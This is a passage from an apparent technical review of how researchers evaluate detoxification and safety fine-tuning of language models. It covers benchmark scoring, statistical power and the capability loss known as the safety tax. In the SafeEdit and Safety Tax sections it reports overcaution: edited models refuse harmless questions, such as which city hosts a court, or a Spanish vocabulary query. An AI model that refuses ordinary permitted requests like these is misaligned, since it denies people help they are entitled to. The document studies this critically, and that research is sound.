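The bound doesn't strictly apply to other detoxification methods, though similar reasoning does. For training filters, the researchers imagine a model that matches its training data perfectly. Filtering that model's output and training a new model on what remains would be equivalent to filtering the original data. If the new model also learned perfectly, it would show the same bias and the same small rise in loss as a model with filtered output. Real training is imperfect, so the argument is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that the bound holds for training filters.

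Suppose a weight edit makes the word "Muslim" 100 times less likely wherever it would occur and changes nothing else. If the word is a single token and appears once in a 100-token text, the loss per token on that text again rises by 0.046. Few passages in a general test set contain the word, so the average rise would be much smaller. ProFS raised GPT-2's loss on WikiText-2 by 0.09, and an effect like this could easily go unnoticed within that rise.

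Counting the generated texts that mention a topic is a more sensitive test. In the DeepMind study, 0.7% of the standard model's continuations contained the word "gay". At that rate, about 70 of 10,000 continuations would contain the word, and a method that suppressed 99% of them would leave about one.

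## General task benchmarks before and after detoxification

Researchers run task benchmarks, which are sets of problems with known answers, before and after detoxification to check whether the model can still answer questions, do arithmetic and follow instructions. Perplexity, repetition counts and topic counts don't measure these abilities, because they describe the text a model predicts or writes.

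Seven papers from 2024 to 2026 give a fair picture of how researchers compare general task performance before and after detoxification. Lu and colleagues tested UniDetox, which trains models on synthetic text. *Detoxification for LLM* trains them on toxic text that has been rewritten to remove the toxicity. *Projecting Out the Malice* introduces GLOSS, a weight edit like ProFS that identifies toxic directions shared across layers. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, a model checks its own output during generation, rewrites anything it flags as toxic, and is then trained on the resulting pairs with DPO.

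*DESTEIN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) steers the output of individual attention heads, most strongly where a simple classifier best separates toxic from non-toxic text. *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation* (Klein and Nabi, 2024) trains a model on paraphrases, pulling the perplexities of the non-toxic versions together and pushing those of the toxic versions away. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents DINM, a method that edits a model's weights, and SafeEdit, a benchmark for testing it.

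| Method | Models | Toxicity measure | Quality measures | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeStein | Six, from GPT-2 Large to LLaMA2-13B | Perspective on RealToxicityPrompts; LLM judges on 100 prompts | Perplexity of output, distinct-n | MMLU, on LLaMA2-13B only |
| UniDetox | GPT-2 XL, OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B, LLaMA2-7B | Detoxify on ToxiGen | Perplexity of output, distinct-n | MMLU |
| Contrastive perplexity | Falcon-7B, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B | HateBERT, a hate speech classifier, on a variant of ToxiGen | Perplexity on WikiText-2, distinct-n, similarity to the prompt, LLM judge | Ten tasks, on Mistral-7B only |
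| DINM | LLaMA2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B | The paper's own safety classifier on SafeEdit | N-gram fluency | TriviaQA, summarisation |
| GLOSS | Six, from 4 to 14 billion parameters | Detoxify on RealToxicityPrompts and PolygloToxicityPrompts | Perplexity on Wikipedia text, n-gram fluency, consistency | None |
| Dataset rewriting | GPT-2 XL, OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B, LLaMA2-7B | Detoxify on ToxiGen | Perplexity of output, distinct-n | MMLU |
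| Self-reflective detoxification | Three Llama 3 models, Qwen2.5-7B | Perspective on ToxiGen | Perplexity | MMLU, GSM8K, recognising implicit hate |

Three of the seven methods were evaluated on only one task benchmark, a multiple-choice test. GLOSS was not evaluated on any, so the paper's claim that it preserves general capabilities is based on measures of text quality. The paper's closest measure to a knowledge test is consistency, which compares the words in a model's text about a subject with those in a Wikipedia article. On Qwen3-14B, consistency fell by 22% (from 0.486 to 0.378), while perplexity rose by only 5%. On Gemma2-9B, consistency hardly changed.

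### How MMLU and GSM8K are scored

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has 14,042 test questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics, each with four possible answers. The prompt contains the question and the answers, labelled A to D, and often a few solved examples. The usual evaluation program doesn't generate any text from the model. It looks up the probability that the model gives to each of the four letters as the next token, and counts the answer as right if the correct letter has the highest probability.

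GSM8K has 1,319 test problems in school arithmetic, such as calculating a customer's change after several purchases. The model writes out its working, and a program extracts the final number and compares it with the correct one, so a model that guessed would score close to zero.

A model can therefore keep its MMLU score even if it has become useless. Suppose that after detoxification a model gives a probability of 0.90 to "I", the start of "I am sorry", 0.04 to the correct letter B, and 0.02 to each of the other three letters. The answer is marked correct because B is the most likely of the four letters, though a user who asked the question would probably get a refusal. A tendency to fall into loops after fifty tokens wouldn't affect the score either.

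Small errors matter more when the model has to write out its answer. If detoxification adds a 0.5% risk of a fatal mistake at each token, a 100-token solution has only a 61% chance ($0.995^{100}$) of avoiding one. Free generation can also exaggerate a loss, because a model that still solves the problem may get no credit if it states the result in an unexpected format. Someone should therefore read a sample of the failures.

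Multiple-choice scores also look better than they are because of guessing. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest among four options, its expected score is $s = k + (1-k)/4$, which gives

$$k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

A fall from 40% to 35% is a loss of one eighth of the score, but under this model $k$ falls from 20% to 13.3%, a loss of one third of the language model's knowledge.

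### What happened to MMLU scores

The last column of this table gives the relative change in $k$. The UniDetox figures come from the higher of its two learning rates, which removed more toxicity. The papers use different numbers of solved examples, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Model | MMLU before (%) | MMLU after (%) | Change in $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeStein | LLaMA2-13B | 55.7 | 53.0 | −9% |
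| UniDetox | GPT-2 XL | 32.07 | 31.42 | −9% |
| UniDetox | OPT-6.7B | 34.36 | 30.18 | −45% |
| UniDetox | Falcon-7B | 39.32 | 33.96 | −37% |
| UniDetox | LLaMA2-7B | 41.74 | 36.25 | −33% |
| Dataset rewriting | GPT-2 XL | 31.81 | 30.83 | −14% |
| Dataset rewriting | OPT-6.7B | 34.10 | 32.79 | −14% |
| Dataset rewriting | Falcon-7B | 39.26 | 35.08 | −29% |
| Dataset rewriting | LLaMA2-7B | 40.89 | 38.60 | −14% |
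| Self-reflective | Llama-3-8B | 46.0 | 47.4 | +7% |
| Self-reflective | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.5 | 47.6 | +0.4% |
| Self-reflective | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.5 | 63.2 | +8% |

*Detoxification for LLM* describes the effect of detoxification on downstream performance as negligible, which is hard to reconcile with the result for Falcon. GPT-2 XL is too weak for the test to be informative, since its score starts only seven points above chance and has little room to fall.

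Most of the losses with UniDetox may come from training on a weaker model's text rather than from detoxification. As a control, Lu and colleagues trained the same models on text sampled from plain GPT-2. LLaMA2-7B stayed about as toxic as before, but its MMLU score fell to 37.75, so training on GPT-2's text may account for four of the 5.5 points lost with UniDetox. This split is approximate because the control and the detoxified version may have used different learning rates. At UniDetox's lower learning rate, LLaMA2-7B scored 37.30 and stayed nearly as toxic as the original, which is consistent with the same explanation.

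The gains from self-reflective detoxification also need careful interpretation. Meta reports an MMLU score of about 69% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with five solved examples in the prompt, while *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* reports 47.5% without examples. A gap that large suggests the test set-up missed much of what the model knew, so a model would appear to have learned something even if it had only become better at giving its answer in the expected form. Still, the method trains models on their own text rather than on another model's, which could plausibly make it less damaging.

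Klein and Nabi ran the widest set of tasks. Their method lowered the share of toxic continuations from Mistral-7B from 33.1% to 4.3%. On eight multiple-choice tests of common sense, reading and science, no score changed by more than two points, and two rose. The largest drop was on TriviaQA, where the model has to write its own answers to quiz questions. Accuracy there fell from 71% to 68%, while GSM8K accuracy fell from 35% to 34%. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose only from 7.20 to 7.27, so it barely reflected the TriviaQA loss.

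They also detoxified the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, which then scored 51% on TriviaQA. They describe this model's score drops as minor, but their table doesn't include its scores before detoxification. Plain Mistral's scores can't be used instead, because instruction tuning itself changes benchmark scores.

### SafeEdit and DINM

SafeEdit tests whether a model resists attempts to make it answer harmful questions. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 60 questions in each of nine categories and combined them with 48 attack prompts. After a method edits the model using one such attack, the edited model must also respond safely to the question alone, other questions, other attack prompts, and new combinations of both. A classifier trained for the benchmark labels each response safe or unsafe with about 97% accuracy.

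DINM needs only a single attack $x$ with one safe and one unsafe response. In the layer where the activations for the two responses differ most, it adjusts one weight matrix over a few steps to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = -c\,\log P_{W'}(y_{\mathrm{safe}} \mid x) + \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{W'}(\cdot\mid q)\,\|\,P_{W}(\cdot\mid q)\big)$$

The first term rewards the safe response. The second penalises any change in the model's predictions for an ordinary question $q$. Here $W$ is the original weights, $W'$ is the edited weights, and $c$ is a constant that balances the two terms. DINM also appends a sentence to every user request, telling the model to answer correctly if the request is reasonable.

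The researchers compared DINM with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and DPO. These are the results for Mistral-7B, with summarisation scored by how many words a summary shares with a reference:

| Version of Mistral-7B | Safe responses (%) | Fluency | Summarisation | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.96 | 5.60 | 16.43 | 51.24 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 87.53 | 4.89 | 20.59 | 10.25 |
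| DPO | 93.70 | 5.38 | 17.48 | 6.12 |
| DINM, average of three runs | 97.12 | 4.34 | 15.16 | 42.88 |

DPO nearly doubled the plain Mistral model's share of safe responses, barely reduced its fluency and slightly improved its summaries, but the model lost almost nine tenths of its correct answers to quiz questions. An evaluation with only the first three columns would have missed that loss and made DPO look excellent. The same training reduced LLaMA2-7B-Chat's TriviaQA accuracy only a little, from 55.15% to 54.63% with supervised fine-tuning and to 50.14% with DPO. The difference may be because the chat model had already learned when to refuse and Mistral hadn't.

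Wang and colleagues do not explain the collapse under fine-tuning and DPO. They did find that models edited with DINM and one other method refused harmless questions, for example by apologising when asked which city hosts the International Criminal Court. All the safe responses in SafeEdit are refusals, so models trained on them could easily learn to do the same. If so, the models may still have the knowledge but refuse to answer.

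In the main experiment, DINM lowered Mistral's TriviaQA accuracy less, from 51.24% to 47.53%, and an ablation suggests that the weight edit wasn't the main cause. The appended sentence without the edit lowered accuracy to 40.82%. The edit without the sentence lowered it only to 50.63%, though the model then resisted fewer attacks. These differences are tentative because accuracy across the three runs in the table had a standard deviation of 4.63 points. Dong and colleagues later found that DINM often produces repetitive text, which is a more serious objection to the method and which Wang and colleagues had also noticed.

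### Averages can hide a loss

The SafeEdit paper also averages fluency, TriviaQA and summarisation scores into one number for general performance. Fluency ranges from 0 to roughly 7 and TriviaQA from 0 to 100, so if a model repeated the same text endlessly, its low fluency score would reduce the average by at most about two points.

An average over questions of the same kind can also hide differences, though to a lesser extent. LLaMA2-13B scored 53.0% on MMLU both with DeStein and with a baseline method, further training on clean text. With DeStein, it scored higher in the humanities (51.1% against 49.3%) and lower in the social sciences (59.8% against 61.2%).

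*SGM* (Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen, 2025) detoxifies models that accept images as well as text. For each neuron in certain layers, it calculates the probability $a$ that the neuron responds more strongly to a random toxic example than to a random harmless one. If $a$ exceeds a threshold, SGM multiplies the neuron's activation by $2(1-a)$, so a neuron with $a = 0.9$ keeps a fifth of its activation. The average share of harmful responses fell from 45.0% to 4.5%.

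MM-Vet tests several abilities with open-ended questions about images. After detoxification, the total score of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, fell from 25.1 to 23.4 (7%), while its score for reading text in images fell from 18.6 to 15.7 (16%). The total alone doesn't show this larger drop, which would matter to someone who uses the model to read receipts.

But MM-Vet has just 218 questions, and only some of them involve reading text. Could the loss be chance?

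### How much a small test can show

If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 85% accuracy, the standard error is 3.6 points for 100 questions and 1.0 point for the 1,319 questions of GSM8K. The true accuracy lies within about two standard errors of the measured accuracy 95% of the time. The standard error of the MM-Vet total is at most 2.9 points, so without results for individual questions, either of the two drops could be due to chance.

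When researchers treat two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions, the uncertainty in the difference includes the sampling error of both. Klein and Nabi's GSM8K score fell from 35% to 34%, and the 95% interval for that change, calculated this way, runs from a gain of 2.6 points to a loss of 4.6. A loss of 4.6 points would be 13% of the model's original correct answers.

A paired comparison is more precise, and it needs no extra computation. Both versions of the model answer the same questions, and most questions are easy or hard for both, so these add nothing to the difference. Let $b$ be the number that the model got right before detoxification and wrong afterwards, and $c$ the number that changed the other way. The fall in accuracy and its standard error are

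$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that on GSM8K the original model scores 85%, and that $b = 60$ and $c = 34$. Accuracy has fallen by 2.0 points with a standard error of 0.7, which is clear evidence of a loss. An unpaired calculation gives a standard error of 1.4 and an inconclusive result.

A small enough test will almost never show a significant drop, however bad the damage, yet papers often treat the absence of one as proof that a model kept its abilities. To show that the abilities survived, researchers need to state in advance the largest loss they would accept (the non-inferiority margin) and show that the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below it. The following invented results use a margin of 2 points.

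| Questions | $b$ | $c$ | Loss (points) | 95% interval | Significant drop? | Loss shown to be under 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 4 | 2.0 | −4.2 to 8.2 | No | No |
| 1,319 | 60 | 34 | 2.0 | 0.5 to 3.4 | Yes | No |
| 14,042 | 600 | 530 | 0.5 | 0.03 to 0.97 | Yes | Yes |

The smallest test showed no statistically significant drop, but its results don't rule out a loss of eight points. The drop on the largest test was statistically significant but too small to matter by the stated standard.

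A test needs more questions to rule out a smaller loss in accuracy. If detoxification changes the outcome on 7% of questions but causes no real loss, a test needs about 1,400 questions for an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below 2 points, and about 5,500 for the same chance of showing that it is below 1 point. GSM8K is just about large enough for the 2-point margin, and MMLU is large enough for either.

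Papers tend to describe the effect on general abilities with adjectives instead of setting a margin for acceptable loss. Wang and colleagues call DINM's effect "relatively minor", and Klein and Nabi call theirs "largely marginal". These descriptions may be fair, but readers can't tell what result would have counted as a failure. Any margin is partly a judgement, because a two-point loss on a knowledge quiz may be fine for a chatbot that writes poems but unacceptable for one that answers medical questions.

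These calculations cover only the choice of questions. Methods that involve training also need several runs, since results vary with the random seed.

### Comparing methods along the trade-off

Most detoxification methods have a setting for their strength, and stronger settings usually do more damage. A single result for each method therefore mixes up how good the method is with how hard someone turned it up. Lu and colleagues report these figures for LLaMA2-7B, with toxicity probability (TP) measured on the kinds of hate speech used to build the methods:

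| Method | TP | Perplexity of output | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 8.56 | 41.74 |
| LM-Steer, which shifts word embeddings | 0.47 | 10.18 | 40.82 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.45 | 9.91 | 39.71 |
| UniDetox, lower learning rate | 0.55 | 9.04 | 37.30 |
| UniDetox, higher learning rate | 0.29 | 7.70 | 36.25 |

DExperts beats the weaker version of UniDetox on both toxicity and MMLU. The comparison with the stronger version is inconclusive because UniDetox removed more toxicity and DExperts kept more accuracy. Settling it would require increasing the strength of DExperts until its toxicity probability also reached 0.29, then running MMLU again.

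To make the comparison fair, Lu and colleagues tuned each rival method to remove as much toxicity as possible while keeping perplexity within 10% of the higher of UniDetox's two values. Using a common standard is sound, but perplexity was a poor choice because repetitive text tends to score well on it. The stronger UniDetox lowered the perplexity of LLaMA2's output but also cut its distinct-2 score from 0.42 to 0.24. DExperts had already reached the perplexity limit, so it couldn't be tuned to remove more toxicity.

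The Falcon-7B results allow a comparison at nearly equal toxicity. DExperts reached a toxicity probability of 0.30 with an MMLU score of 37.88%, and the stronger UniDetox reached 0.33 with 33.96%. DExperts was better on both measures, although the paper says that UniDetox gave the best detoxification on this model. However, DExperts' output had a worse perplexity, at 28.71 against 7.85 for UniDetox.

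Methods can also be compared by how much they reduce toxicity for the same capability loss. DeStein and further training on clean text both brought LLaMA2-13B to 53.0% on MMLU, but DeStein cut toxicity probability from 0.56 to 0.19, while further training cut it only to 0.44.

The fullest comparison runs every method at several strengths and plots accuracy against toxicity. If one method's curve is always above another's, it is more accurate at every level of toxicity. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much toxicity the developer can tolerate. Each model needs its own curves, because the same setting has very different effects on different models. At one setting, task arithmetic, which subtracts the weight changes learned from toxic text, raised the perplexity of OPT-6.7B's output to 26 and of Falcon-7B's output to 276. Researchers should also choose settings on one set of prompts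 and report results on another, or they will tend to pick settings that did well by chance.

The papers on UniDetox, DeStein and GLOSS all plot toxicity against perplexity rather than task accuracy. Li and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large's perplexity rises sharply only after toxicity has fallen to a very low level, and they conclude that the collapse beyond that point has no practical effect. Task accuracy could start to fall much earlier. For example, DINM made Mistral worse at answering quiz questions, and DPO nearly destroyed that ability while the model's text stayed fluent.

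### What a task battery should cover

A task battery should test the abilities that users rely on and those that the method seems most likely to damage. Knowledge meets both criteria, and should preferably be tested with free answers as well as multiple choice. The SafeEdit results are the best evidence for this, since TriviaQA showed a collapse that the other measures did not show.

Mathematics benchmarks test whether a model can carry out a series of steps without making a mistake. GSM8K is a reasonable choice for small models, but the strongest models now solve nearly all of it, so evaluating them requires harder problems.

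Code is worth testing because one wrong token can break a program, and because harmless code contains words that a detoxification method might suppress, such as `kill`, the standard Unix command for ending a process. None of the seven papers tests code, so whether this happens in practice is unknown. HumanEval, a popular set of Python problems scored by running the solutions, has only 164 items. Under the same assumptions as before, it could rule out only losses of about six points or more.

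Training a chat model on text that doesn't look like a chat, as UniDetox does, can weaken its ability to follow instructions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice questions, and the models then answered unrelated requests with single letters. An easy way to detect such problems would be to test models on instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit.

The standard toxicity test stops after 20 tokens, but methods that intervene at every token have many more chances to damage the text in an essay. The closest evidence comes from summarisation, which requires reading a long text but writing only a short one. In the main SafeEdit experiment, DINM lowered Mistral's summarisation score from 16.43 to 13.01. In dialogue, an apology or refusal in one turn also becomes part of the prompt for the next, but none of the seven papers tests conversations with several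 turns.

They don't test multi-step tool use either, where a model might search files, run commands and act on the results. Small losses in accuracy compound over many steps. If a task takes 30 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds 74% of the time. At 98% per step, it succeeds 55% of the time. A one-point loss, too small to notice on most benchmarks, would therefore reduce the number of completed tasks by about a quarter. Real agents can correct some mistakes, so the actual effect may be smaller.

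A research group with a few graphics cards can't run every benchmark on every model and setting, and testing GPT-2 on tool use would be pointless. But the basic tests take relatively little compute. A toxicity test with 10,000 prompts and 25 continuations of 20 tokens generates five million tokens, while GSM8K, at about 200 tokens per solution, generates roughly a twentieth of that. Klein and Nabi estimate that their experiments and tuning took 2,500 hours of GPU time, while a single training run took about an hour and a half. Running a few more benchmarks on the final model would have added little to that total.

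The objection is stronger for tool use, which needs a working software environment and long runs, and for trade-off curves, which require running every test at each setting. A group could run tests that need little compute at every setting and save the full set for the original model and one or two finished versions. Freely available tools such as lm-evaluation-harness, which Klein and Nabi used, handle the prompts and scoring for many standard tasks.

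## Loss of reasoning ability after safety fine-tuning

Safety fine-tuning further trains a finished model to produce less harmful output. Researchers call any ability the model loses through this training the safety tax or, in older papers, the alignment tax. It makes sense to test reasoning for this loss because small errors add up over a long solution.

### Early evidence from InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, measured toxicity and task performance in the same models. Their aim was to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by people, then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores that a reward model gave its answers. Scores on several standard tests fell, so they added ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data to the last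 step. The full objective, which training maximises, is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi(z)\right]$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The term with $\beta$ penalises the model $\pi$ for drifting away from $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$, the model before reinforcement learning. The term with $\gamma$ rewards it for still predicting the original training text $z$. These are the results for the largest version, with 175 billion parameters:

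| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised training only | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning plus original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, no instruction | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity score, told to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| SQuADv2 (reading), with solved examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic), with solved examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
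| DROP, without solved examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, with solved examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Adding the original text recovered most of the loss when the prompt contained solved examples. It did little for DROP without examples. The model with only supervised training had lost almost as much there, so reinforcement learning can't be the main cause of that loss. Raising $\beta$ instead didn't work. In the 1.3-billion-parameter version, even a hundred times the usual value didn't restore scores on SQuADv2 and DROP. That makes sense because the penalty applies only to answers to users' prompts, so it does little to protect skills those prompts don't require.

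InstructGPT was slightly less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful and about as toxic without that instruction, and human raters agreed on both points. When told to be biased and offensive, it was considerably more toxic than GPT-3 (0.400 against 0.285). Raters found the supervised-only model the least toxic but its continuations the least plausible. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that its output was very short or degenerate.

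Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked the loss of ability during training. They repeatedly fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on the answers it generated that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension steadily worsened, while common-sense accuracy improved at first and then fell. A developer who ran only a common-sense test early in training would have seen a gain.

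The simplest remedy they tried was also the best. If $\theta_0$ stands for the model's weights before this training and $\theta$ for the weights after it, the averaged model has the weights

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and retained abilities than nearly all the other methods, including early stopping and penalties on changes to the weights. It also beat adding original training text on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much old text as new data. That text still covered only about 0.01% of the original corpus, which may be why it helped so little. Lin and colleagues then improved on plain averaging by choosing a separate $\alpha$ for each block of layers. None of this was free, since every method that preserved abilities also gave up some reward.

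### A thousand refusals and a reasoning model

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that safety fine-tuning can make such a model lose far more ability than InstructGPT did. They used s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on worked solutions. That training had made the model much better at mathematics and science, but it had also raised its share of harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions from 16.7% to 60.4%.

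Huang and colleagues tried two sets of 1,000 examples each. In the first, DirectRefusal, every harmful question is followed by the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", and then a refusal. The second is a sample from the dataset in *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), where a model reasons at length about the request before declining it. Huang and colleagues trained all of the model's weights for five epochs (passes through the data), which took ten minutes on eight graphics cards with the short refusals.

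They then ran three tests: AIME24 (30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition), GPQA (198 graduate-level science questions with four options each) and MATH500 (500 competition problems).

| Version | AIME24 (%) | GPQA (%) | MATH500 (%) | Average (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
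| + short refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| + long reasoned refusals | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Fine-tuning on short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model then solved 244 of the 500 problems in MATH500, down from 458. It did worse on all three tests than the original chat model had before being trained to reason.

Fine-tuning on long refusals reduced reasoning ability less, but it also prevented fewer harmful answers. The model solved 21 fewer MATH500 problems, 14 fewer GPQA questions and 3 fewer AIME problems, and it still answered almost a third of the harmful questions harmfully. Its average score across the three benchmarks fell by 7 points, which overstates the loss because each AIME problem moves the average by 1.1 points and each MATH500 problem by less than 0.1. The 3 AIME problems account for nearly half of the drop.

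Huang and colleagues report only GPQA scores and the share of harmful answers for two other reasoning models built on Qwen models of the same size. Each cell lists the results for the original model, short refusals and long refusals, in that order.

| Model | GPQA (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6 / 40.4 / 54.5 | 50.7 / 6.3 / 42.1 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5 / 34.9 / 41.4 | 29.5 / 1.2 / 30.5 |

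Fine-tuning on the short refusals lowered all three models' GPQA scores by at least 14 points. After fine-tuning on the long refusals, the DeepSeek model answered only two fewer questions correctly, but it didn't become much safer. LIMO's score fell by 8 points and it became no safer, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's general statement that either dataset restores safety.

The models may have stopped working through the problems rather than forgotten how to solve them. An experiment by Jiang and colleagues makes this plausible. They forced a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to skip its reasoning by starting each response with an empty thinking section. Without any training, this raised its share of safe answers on a set of harmful requests from 36.4% to 99.7%. Training on a thousand copies of one short thought could have a similar effect, and a reasoning model that hardly reasons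 will be bad at mathematics. Counting the refusals among the failed solutions and measuring the length of the other failed solutions would help show whether the models lost the skill or stopped using it.

### What this says about detoxification

The training in these experiments targeted many kinds of harmful requests, of which toxic language is only one. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the model is asked what "the f word" is in Spanish. The original model reasoned for several hundred words and gave the correct verb. After training on the long refusals, the model listed other Spanish swearwords and wrongly concluded that no direct equivalent starts with f. After training on the short refusals, it declined to answer. The automatic judge marked the first two answers as hateful and offensive, though a vocabulary answer is not obviously rude to anyone.

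The size of the loss can't be carried over to detoxification, because few detoxification methods train a model to refuse. Most fine-tune it on clean text or on pairs of continuations, and some don't train it at all. But the result still shows that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples with no mathematics in them can severely damage a model's mathematical ability. The UniDetox control found a smaller loss, with LLaMA2-7B dropping four points on MMLU after training on ordinary GPT-2 text. Anyone who detoxifies a reasoning model by fine-tuning should test its reasoning afterwards. None of the seven detoxification papers compared in the previous section ran a task benchmark on a reasoning model.

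### The dispute over SafeChain

Jiang and colleagues reported that their dataset makes reasoning models safer and preserves their performance in mathematics and coding. Huang and colleagues present their results as contradicting this, but the two experiments differ so much that both could be right.

To build SafeChain, Jiang and colleagues gave 50,000 prompts to a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, generated five responses to each, and kept only prompts for which a guard model judged all five safe. That left 40,000 examples, of which 55% are harmless requests with helpful answers. They trained for two epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Huang and colleagues used only harmful requests and trained for five epochs at a learning rate five times as high. The amount of training can't explain why Huang and colleagues' models lost more reasoning ability, because they were trained on only 5,000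 examples in total, counting repeats, while Jiang and colleagues' models were trained on 80,000.

Jiang and colleagues also built a control set with the same prompts but answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that doesn't write out its reasoning. Each cell lists the scores of the original model, the control and SafeChain, in that order.

| Test | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (%) | R1-Distill-Llama-8B (%) |
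|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.0 / 75.7 / 79.5 | 74.1 / 69.7 / 74.1 |
| MATH-500 | 83.4 / 79.4 / 83.6 | 86.6 / 70.0 / 83.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0 / 33.3 / 33.3 | 16.7 / 16.7 / 43.3 |
| HumanEval (code) | 39.0 / 62.2 / 63.4 | 45.1 / 51.2 / 54.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 39.3 / 14.5 / 39.6 | 40.4 / 17.4 / 40.5 |
| Safe answers, StrongReject | 36.4 / 95.2 / 53.4 | 46.6 / 98.1 / 62.3 |

The reported gains are the weakest part of the evidence. On AIME, one model went from 12 correct answers to 10 and the other from 5 to 13, but with 30 problems and a single answer to each, changes of this size are weak evidence about reasoning ability. On HumanEval, the Qwen model improved from 39.0% to 63.4%, but *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 89.6% for the same model before any safety training. The low starting score in the SafeChain experiment probably came from a formatting or repetition problem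 that the fine-tuning partly fixed. Fine-tuning on the control data raised the HumanEval score almost as much, although it cut the same model's LiveCodeBench score by more than half.

Without those gains, the SafeChain results look fairly similar to Huang and colleagues'. In both papers, training on answers without real reasoning made the models very safe but seriously damaged their reasoning ability. Training on long reasoning did much less damage, but the models still gave many unsafe answers. The papers differ on whether long reasoning causes a small loss of reasoning ability or none. The loss was close to zero for the DeepSeek models in both papers and clearly larger for s1.1 and LIMO.

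Huang and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because a DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain responses. Training on them would change other DeepSeek models less, since the responses resemble what those models would write anyway. This was a guess based on only three models, but researchers could test it by rewriting the data.

### Rewriting the safety data in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Before fine-tuning a model, their method, DGR, has that same model rewrite each safety example in its own words, first the reasoning and then the answer. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it, DGR keeps the original text. The researchers then fine-tune the model as before.

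The experiments used s1.1-7B and three datasets, DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT, each with about 1,000 examples. STAR-1 contains careful reasoning about safety policies, and R1-ACT follows a fixed sequence of steps. Accuracy is the average score on GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

| Training data | Accuracy, original data (%) | Accuracy, rewritten data (%) | Harmful answers, original / rewritten (%) |
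|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | n/a | 55.1 |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 1.2 / 1.9 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 17.1 / 4.8 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 40.0 / 39.9 |

Rewriting recovered about three quarters of the accuracy lost with DirectRefusal, more than half with R1-ACT and a fifth with STAR-1. The model still scored at least nine points below its starting level in every case. On s1.1-32B, with AIME24 in place of MMLU-Pro, DirectRefusal lowered the average from 68.4% to 47.0%, but the rewritten version only to 60.1%.

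The 32-billion-parameter run is also the closest to a replication of Huang and colleagues' main result. Both papers fine-tuned the same model on the same short refusals, and both measured 35.4% accuracy on GPQA afterward. But MATH500 accuracy was 74.4% in the newer paper and 48.8% in the older one. The loss of reasoning ability is real, but its size on any one test depends on details that neither paper identifies.

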